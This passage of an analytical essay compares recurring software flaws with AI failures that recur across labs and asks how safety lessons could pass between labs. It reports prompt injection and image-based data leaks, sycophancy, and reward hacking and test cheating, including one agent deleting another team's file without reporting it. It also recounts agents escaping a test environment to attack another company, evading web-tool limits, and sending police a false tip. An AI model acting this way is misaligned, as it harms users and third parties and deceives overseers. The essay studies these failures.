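Few people in 2013 knew that a JNDI query could run code from another computer, and two researchers presented the technique at a security conference only in 2016. So accepting the feature was closer to a new mistake than to a recurrence. Keeping it on by default after 2016 is harder to excuse, although Goers told Prechelt and Fischer that "nobody in their right minds" would expect JNDI to behave that way.

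Prechelt and Fischer don't expect cultural analysis to prevent small, isolated slips. For those, they recommend that programmers learn the most dangerous mistakes and pay attention. Kern's experience at Google suggests that safer interfaces would prevent more of them. Even Log4j could have been made safer without changing anyone's values. The user who complained in 2014 had asked for lookups to be off by default, which would have kept most programs safe whether or not Goers remembered the feature.

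## Do AI failures recur across labs and products in the same way?

Log4Shell began with a program that acted on text from strangers, and AI models can do the same. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's question and any email or web page the user asks about as one stream of text. If the email contains an instruction to the model, the model may follow it. This failure, called prompt injection, is probably the AI failure most like SQL injection. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cheating on tasks look less like software bugs, but they have also appeared at one firm after another.

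### Prompt injection in chat products

Riley Goodside, an expert in writing instructions for language models, posted examples of the problem in September 2022. The programmer Simon Willison almost immediately named it "prompt injection", after SQL injection, and within a week admitted that he didn't know how to solve it.

A language model has no equivalent of bound parameters. It processes instructions and data together, and its developers can only train it to give some parts of the text more weight than others. Training lowers the odds of a successful attack, but an attacker can often try again. In a 2025 contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave in specified ways. About 62,000 succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). At that 3.4% success rate, 100 independent attempts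 would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

By the spring of 2023, researchers had shown how prompt injection could leak private data from chat products. Many of these products display pictures from web addresses that the model supplies. Hidden instructions in a document can lead the model to include private details in such an address. When the product loads the picture, it sends those details to whoever runs the server, without the user clicking on anything. Automatic link previews create the same risk.

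This leak has a much better remedy than prompt injection itself. The product can refuse to load anything from an address outside a short approved list. Ordinary code enforces the rule, so it holds regardless of what the model writes, much like Kern's invariant for database queries. The rule fails if an approved service passes data on to others, and it doesn't stop an assistant that can send email from leaking data that way.

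In 2023, Microsoft fixed a leak of this kind in Bing Chat after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it. Rehberger found another in Google's Bard months after the Bing case became public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had heard about the problem in spring 2023 but introduced only a partial defence, in December. Researchers later found similar leaks in GitHub's coding assistant (2024), GitLab's (2025) and Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025).

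All the later firms could have known about the problem. Microsoft owned GitHub and had already repaired Bing. But Microsoft 365 Copilot did restrict outside images, and the researchers got past the restriction through an approved Microsoft service, so that case looks more like an incomplete repair than a forgotten lesson. The other cases are fairly similar to the recurrence of SQL injection, because separate product teams made a mistake whose remedy was public and fairly simple.

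### Sycophancy

Researchers at Anthropic measured sycophancy in language models in 2022. The next year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They concluded that a likely cause is training assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Also in 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google published a partial remedy, which was to train models further on simple artificial examples in which the right answer didn't depend on the user's stated opinion.

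On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another signal that was holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in trials with a small number of users, but none of the checks before the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had released it even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

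OpenAI could have known that its models might be sycophantic, because Sharma and colleagues had tested them. Its published rules for model behaviour already prohibited sycophancy, but it had no test to enforce that rule. The developers of wwwthreads were in a similar position, since they knew about escaping and still left four fields unquoted.

In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1, which had a sycophancy rate of about 20% by xAI's own measurements, up from 7% for Grok 4. GPT-4o's sycophancy had made news around the world seven months earlier, and xAI's test had detected the problem in Grok 4.1 before release, so this case can't be explained by ignorance of the problem or the lack of a test.

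Sycophancy has persisted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, gives a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, tested in November 2026. Gray Swan and xAI used different tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints about AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and labels 328 of 3,607 as sycophancy. Nobody has verified these complaints, and an AI model assigned the labels, so they show little more than that users still notice the problem.

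### Cheating on tasks

AI developers often train and test models with automatic checks, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. Models sometimes satisfy the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST says AI researchers "have long known" about this problem. In an example OpenAI published in 2016, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

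The usual remedies are to design tasks with fewer loopholes, train models not to exploit them, tell models not to cheat and monitor what they do. Each helps somewhat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models received no warning, 37.1% of their apparent successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under those instructions, and four cheated more under some of the warnings than with no warning.

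AI models from many labs have cheated on tests. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR found cheating in more than 30% of some test runs of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts that a year later, METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of another test. It also describes agents at Alibaba's Qwen team that looked for other commands after the team blocked a route to the answers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do.

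One case closely resembles an old software flaw. SWE-bench tests models by having them fix real bugs in open-source programs. Its copies of those programs included their later version history, which contained the developers' own fixes. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that models were looking up the answers in that history, and the maintainers removed it. IQuest-Coder, a Chinese model released in January 2026, still got roughly a quarter of its correct answers this way, apparently because the model's developers had used an outdated copy of the test. The flaw had an exact cause and a complete fix, and they could have found both with a short search.

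### Gray Swan's figures

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. Its cheating test covers 20 models in 25 scenarios, and the published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios run in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

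| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

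The small differences in this table mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could easily rank above or below its neighbours. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for a lab to train a model on them. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

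Anthropic's and Google's figures suggest that labs can reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash is Google's cheaper line, so the models' ages may not be the only reason for the second difference. xAI must have known that agents cheat, but it may not have known how OpenAI got its rate below 1%, because labs seldom publish their full training methods. By contrast, the 1998 article in Phrack explained SQL injection and how to prevent it.

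A lab that does well on one failure may do badly on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection from outside content, and that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the weakest. Attacks on the Nvidia model succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which presumably means that at least one of 15 attempts worked in 94.3% of cases, since 94.3% of 15 isn't a whole number.

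### Anthropic's tests on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

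The sensitive form was on a Philadelphia police page and asked for tips about an unsolved homicide. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the page because Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't contain a description.

Claude's instructions did not prevent it from sending Philadelphia police a false homicide tip through a web form. They forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of forbidden actions has the same weakness as a filter that lists dangerous characters, because whoever writes it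 has to think of every case in advance. A web tool that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the tip without such a list.

Monitoring also failed. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic did not find it in its test logs until 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Nobody at the company or the police knew about it for those 72 days, because the police department's notification email had gone to spam. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

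Anthropic had already found more serious incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some relevant records, including those of a January incident. It then searched roughly 481 million and reported on 9 September that it had found no other case as severe. The October report doesn't contradict this, because Anthropic considers the false tip much less severe, but on 9 September the tip was already 53 days old and still undiscovered.

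In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July, three days after Claude had submitted the tip, so it would be unfair to say that Anthropic ignored a lesson from OpenAI here.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The program probably wouldn't have stopped the false tip, because Claude was supposed to have internet access in that test. Anthropic also searched transcripts from recent tests of unreleased models and found various configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the test environment.

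### Where the comparison holds

Buyers can't easily see these failures, just as they can't see how a program builds its database queries. In Kouremetis's tests, models appeared to solve 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and some models' scores were up to five times too high. A customer who chose a model by its apparent score could have picked one that cheated often. Public tests such as Gray Swan's make the failures they cover easier for buyers to see.

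Commercial pressure may contribute to AI failures too, but it is harder to document. OpenAI released the sycophantic update after good results in user trials, though a few testers were uneasy, and it doesn't say in its account that a deadline was decisive. xAI released Grok 4.1 after measuring more sycophancy, presumably because it thought the model's other improvements outweighed this. Outsiders can't tell how much competition influenced either decision.

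AI labs also share components, as the ShadowMQ flaws in their inference servers showed. One outside partner built all the tests in which Claude broke into real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the tests' open internet connection to a misunderstanding between that partner and Anthropic. Other labs that buy tests from the same partner may get the same mistake.

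Agents can copy failures from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models, giving teams a shared record of their members' work. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

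This resembles copied code, where fixing the original leaves the copies vulnerable. Rejecting one agent's cheat does not remove it from the record that other agents read, so a developer would also have to delete or hide the rejected work. But Vaid's experiments concern agents working together, and don't show that cheating spreads from one lab's models to another's.

### Where the comparison breaks down

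SQL injection is caused by a line of code that joins a visitor's text to a query. When the text supplies only a value in the query, an engineer can fix the flaw completely by replacing that line, and can explain why the attack no longer works. GPT-4o's sycophancy came from billions of numbers that training had adjusted, so OpenAI could not trace it to a line of code and could only say which change in training had probably caused it.

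A repair to a model is also less permanent than a corrected database query, which stays correct until somebody edits it. Further training can unintentionally undo an earlier improvement, as seems to have happened with the April 2025 update. Repeated testing is therefore more important for models than for a query that a compiler has already checked.

It can be hard to say what counts as an AI failure. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which the researcher asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess as a test of "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of ability as the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. Perhaps the model had counted the tools it was given as part of its ability. Five games are very few, and Kouremetis found that explicit rules often don't stop cheating.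 Still, some of what researchers count as cheating may come from vague instructions, whereas a query that lets a stranger log in as Alice is clearly a failure.

Sycophancy is even harder to define, because a model should change its answer when the user is right. Many users also enjoy mild flattery, so a company has a reason to keep some of it, whereas no customer wants an SQL injection flaw.

AI also differs from web software in how many organisations a lesson has to reach. A great many teams write web applications, but only a few labs train the leading models, so a safety lesson that reached perhaps a dozen labs would improve most of the models people use. These labs employ specialists who read each other's papers, which makes a repeated failure harder to excuse there than at a small web vendor. But the advantage applies only to failures that a lab can correct in the model. The image leaks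 arose in chat products, which many thousands of teams build. Better defaults in the tools those teams use could help them much as Django helps a small web vendor.

### Are remedies missing or unused?

A lab can't adopt a remedy that nobody has found. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how hard such remedies are to find. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, prompt injection and reward hacking, in small, freely downloadable models.

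Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. An agent read a survey of published research, proposed a training method and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on several benchmarks (standard tests). The agents posted their results to a shared forum, and the process continued for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the program calculated

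```
share of gap closed = (new score - old score)
                      / (perfect score - old score)
```

It combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the product of the two shares. A method that closed 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on the other would score √(0.50 × 0.08) = 20%, while one that closed 60% and 0% would score 0%. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving results on only one benchmark.

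The best method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven failures, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

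For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on the approach that Wei and colleagues published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could partly be luck. Still, Alibaba released one of the small models, Qwen3.5-2B, about three years after Wei and colleagues' paper, and half an hour of similar training made it less sycophantic. For this model at least, the developer had not fully applied a useful remedy that already existed.

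Even with the survey, though, the agents left about 70% of the sycophancy gap open. Most methods also seem to have made the models worse at following exact instructions, such as keeping to a required format. On a test of this skill, the improved models scored lower for all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them, including prompt injection. The falls were within the test's margin of error, so the models still passed the researchers' check on general ability. But a fall in all ten is unlikely to be pure chance, and a company whose customers need precise formatting might reasonably decide not to use these methods.

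Small models are also easier to experiment on than the ones most people use. In an early trial on a large model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. It needed only about 2,400 examples, which suggests that known failures can be reduced with fairly little data in large models too. But the researchers used the same kind of audit to choose the examples and to report the result, which probably makes the result look a little better than it is.

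The automated researchers showed one of the failures they were studying. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. None of the reported results came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that a model that pursued high scores more strongly might be harder to catch.

The evidence that remedies go unused is stronger for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something harmful. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four leading models under identical conditions. Two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood the attacks. Breaking the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences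 that other developers already run in their products, so xAI and Google could presumably have afforded them.

Labs also don't always use the monitoring available to them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by an evaluation organisation, includes cases in which agents overstepped their instructions and then misled the user. No agent in these cases effectively disabled the monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The false tip to the Philadelphia police fits this description, since the evidence sat in Anthropic's own logs for ten weeks.

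Wider adoption of existing remedies would probably greatly reduce the failures that researchers can already measure, even though most of these remedies are partial. Fixing the image leaks would take little new research, and the gap between the best and worst cheating rates suggests that some labs have methods that others lack or don't use. Wider adoption can't fully prevent prompt injection, because no complete defence exists yet.

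Chen and colleagues' approach also depends on having a benchmark for the failure. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written one, and others may appear only when an agent works for days. The automated researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour of training. If each trial took a week, five agents working in parallel would need more than a year to test 300 ideas.

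## What could carry safety lessons from one AI lab to another?

OpenAI's agents cheated far less often than xAI's in Gray Swan's tests, so OpenAI probably knows things that would help xAI. A regulator, an industry body, a published paper or a newly hired engineer could carry that knowledge to xAI. These routes differ in what they transmit, who has to act on it and what discourages people from using them. For most of them, there is very little evidence that they have changed what any lab does.

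### Incident reports to regulators

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI (the most powerful general-purpose models) that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. This is how three of the four laws stand in December 2026:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
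| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab has good reason to believe an incident happened | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| What counts | Catastrophic harm, injury from stolen models or loss of control, some deception by a model | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights |
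| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly report from January 2027 | Anonymised yearly report from January 2028 | No regular report; officials must protect confidential information |

The New York rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and CounselStack reproduces the California ones. Most leading labs have signed the EU's voluntary code, which gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

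New York's ordinary reporting deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but which incidents the laws cover matters more. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or loss of control over a model must be reported only if it leads to death or injury. National Law Review describes much the same list for California. If thieves copied a leading model and nobody got hurt, neither law would require a report.

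The same gap excluded the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state put the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody seems to have been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The only category that requires neither injury nor damage on that scale is deception of the developer, which must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code might have covered the attack as a cybersecurity breach. But the EU duties apply to models on the European market, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

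A report may also contain little that another lab could use. Both state laws require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not the cause or the remedy. OpenAI could have met such a requirement by writing that its agents had left a test environment and attacked another company. A rival would learn much more from Narayan's detail that the agents found an unintended way to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The EU code does call for an analysis of the root cause. New York may come to require one too, since its new office can consider further rules on information after an incident and on plans for sharing it, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

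Neither state law ensures that a report reaches another lab. California's officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York's may pass it to other government bodies. The public can't get it through a records request, and even California's legislators may receive a redacted copy, according to CalMatters (2025). Narayan proposes that states exchange such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help regulators in other states but not engineers at other labs.

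The remaining channel is the yearly reports. If a lab discovered an incident on 2 January 2027, it would have to tell New York within about three days and California by 17 January. A rival lab might read about it in January 2028, without the company's name and probably without the technical details. With only a dozen or so leading labs, officials would struggle to describe an unusual failure in detail without revealing which lab had it.

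This is less of a defect if the laws exist to inform governments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy, but warns that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. California's first yearly report isn't due until January, so outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents labs have reported, let alone whether any lab changed something because of another's report.

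### Private exchange

Labs can tell each other things that they would never publish. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The arrangement is voluntary, and neither xAI nor any Chinese lab is a member. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the exchange works. It may have prevented repeated failures, but outsiders can't check because the Forum keeps its alerts and members' responses to them private.

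Some people want a larger centre with government involvement. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects members' reports of attacks and sends out warnings. The US government's AI Action Plan proposed one for AI in July 2025, and the law firm Mintz (2026) describes federal plans to coordinate sharing of AI-related threat intelligence across critical infrastructure. Existing centres could serve as models. For example, California offers its public bodies free membership in a multi-state centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

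More than 20 leaders and experts ranked possible improvements to AI security for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), placing information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for or founded companies that sell AI security services, but its disclosure statement doesn't single out information sharing as a recommendation that would bring them business. The ranking shows that well-placed people want a trusted channel and don't think they have one yet, but not that members would use it. A centre designed around attackers might also offer little help with failures such as sycophancy, which involve no attacker.

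Governments and companies made a broader promise on 9 November 2026 in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). This makes the promise hard to enforce, because a signer could wait a year before sending an alert without missing a deadline. The Call is less than a month old, so it is too early to expect results.

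### The 2025 joint evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it studied from both companies except OpenAI's o3. It also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and got more wrong.

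In the exchange, the companies shared tests and results, so each could discover failures that its own tests had missed, but neither had to act on them. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5 on sycophancy and misuse, but it had released that model about three weeks before the results came out and may well have been working on the improvements anyway. Felstead sees a drawback in testing models that were already public, because a lab that learns of a flaw after release has already exposed its users to it.

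### Publications and staff

Publication reaches everyone, including labs that belong to no forum. A lab usually releases a new model with a system card, a document that reports the model's abilities, its risks and the results of safety tests. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a similar report before they deploy a new frontier model. System cards describe failures better than they explain how to train them away. Research papers sometimes explain the remedy, as Google's 2023 paper on sycophancy did, but a lab will use one only if it is looking for a remedy. OpenAI, for example, wasn't testing for sycophancy when it released its flattering update two years later.

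*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measure of how far labs are from using each other's best safety practices. Twelve companies had published a framework, a document that sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks. The paper scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54%.

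All of those practices were in public documents, so secrecy can't explain the gap. Technical difficulty can't explain all of it either, because the gap was widest for governance, where the best available practices would score 75% and the median was 20%. Appointing an executive to oversee risk requires no new research, yet the median company scored zero for this, while Anthropic scored 75%. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. Still, publishing these practices apparently hasn't been enough to get other companies to adopt them. Copying could make matters worse, because several companies measure acceptable risk partly against what their competitors do. If one lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow.

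Staff who change labs can carry lessons that documents leave out, such as which remedies a lab tried and abandoned. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future systems, joined Anthropic in 2024. California does not enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. But, as in software firms, a newcomer who knows a remedy still has to persuade the new employer to use it. People who change jobs can also bring knowledge of the law. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

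### Why labs hold back

A lab that explains how it reduced cheating may have to describe its training data and methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. It can more easily describe the failure alone, which helps a rival that hasn't noticed the problem but not one that knows about it and lacks a remedy. Hiring staff from another lab raises the same difficulty. In 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's engineers to obtain trade secrets.

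A frank account of a failure can also become evidence in court. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Exempting incident reports from public-records requests doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand over documents. The RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate text, gives private individuals no right to sue over violations but leaves them free to sue on other grounds. Congress went further for aviation and barred courts from admitting the accident investigation board's conclusions as evidence in damages suits. A similar rule for AI would make labs more candid, but victims would lose some useful evidence.

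Details can also help attackers. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of characters that made the models answer harmful requests, and many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. A lab that publishes such an attack endangers its rivals, but they can't defend against it if they haven't heard of it. Software researchers tell the affected companies first and publish after the repair. Warning a dozen labs is much easier than warning the unknown users of a copied file. But some flaws, such as prompt injection, have no complete repair, so there may never be a safe date to publish them.

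### Competition law

Labs also worry that cooperation will look like collusion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some almost automatically, such as agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

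Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation between labs, including sharing incidents and testing each other's models, would probably survive an antitrust challenge if the participants left out commercially sensitive material such as prices and release dates. An agreement to pause development together is riskier because it restricts output. But even lawyers who expect to win a case may advise labs against cooperating. Private companies can sue as well as the government, successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and in December 2024 the US competition authorities withdrew the guidelines that had explained how they assess cooperation between competitors.

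One answer Felstead considers is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already protects joint research. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason, and participants who notify the authorities can limit damages to actual losses. Much joint safety testing would probably qualify. However, the rule-of-reason guarantee covers people making or carrying out a contract, so it may not cover an informal warning from one engineer to another. The Act also excludes restrictions on output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover agreed pauses.

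A simpler model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models. Felstead supports the idea. However, an exemption lasts only as long as the law containing it, and the 2015 Act lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it.

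The competition authorities could act sooner by issuing new guidelines, or by reviewing a proposed exchange when labs ask them to. But guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs or the next administration. Felstead also observes that labs don't violate competition law if they pause because a law requires it. The same reasoning should apply to sharing, so a government could remove the legal risk by ordering labs to exchange incident reports.

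All these proposals would allow labs to cooperate, but only a legal duty would require them to. Even with such a duty, a lab could receive a warning and not act on it.

### Aviation: confidential reports and binding orders

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

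The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a system for reporting near misses. Pilots and controllers didn't trust the agency that could punish them, so NASA has run the system since 1976. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details from each report, then send out alerts and publish lessons for the whole industry. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days will usually escape a penalty. The anonymity works partly because there are so many pilots. NASA can describe a botched landing in detail without identifying the crew, but with only a dozen AI labs, it would be much harder to describe an incident without identifying the lab.

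A NASA alert is only advice, but the FAA can issue a binding order called an airworthiness directive. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can order every operator to inspect those aircraft, repair them or stop flying them. An airline that ignores the directive breaks the law each time it flies one of them. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type, including those of Alaska's competitor United, until their operators had inspected them.

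A binding order can spread a remedy quickly, but the remedy may be inadequate. Nine days after a 737 MAX 8 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued a directive requiring operators to add flight manual instructions for pilots whose aircraft wrongly pushed its nose down. The aircraft needed a safer design, but the directive left the software unchanged. In March 2019 the same software contributed to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people.

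Flying has become safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training contributed, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the reporting system or the directives. The FAA likewise attributes an 83% fall in the risk of death on US airlines between 1998 and 2008 partly to a joint government and industry safety team and partly to new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

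The aftermath of the TWA crash gives more specific and stronger evidence than a general improvement over fifty years. The FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are about to fly into the ground, and such crashes soon became much rarer. Controllers also got an automatic warning of low-flying aircraft around that time, so the decline can't all be attributed to the device.

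### Nuclear power: inspection by competitors' engineers

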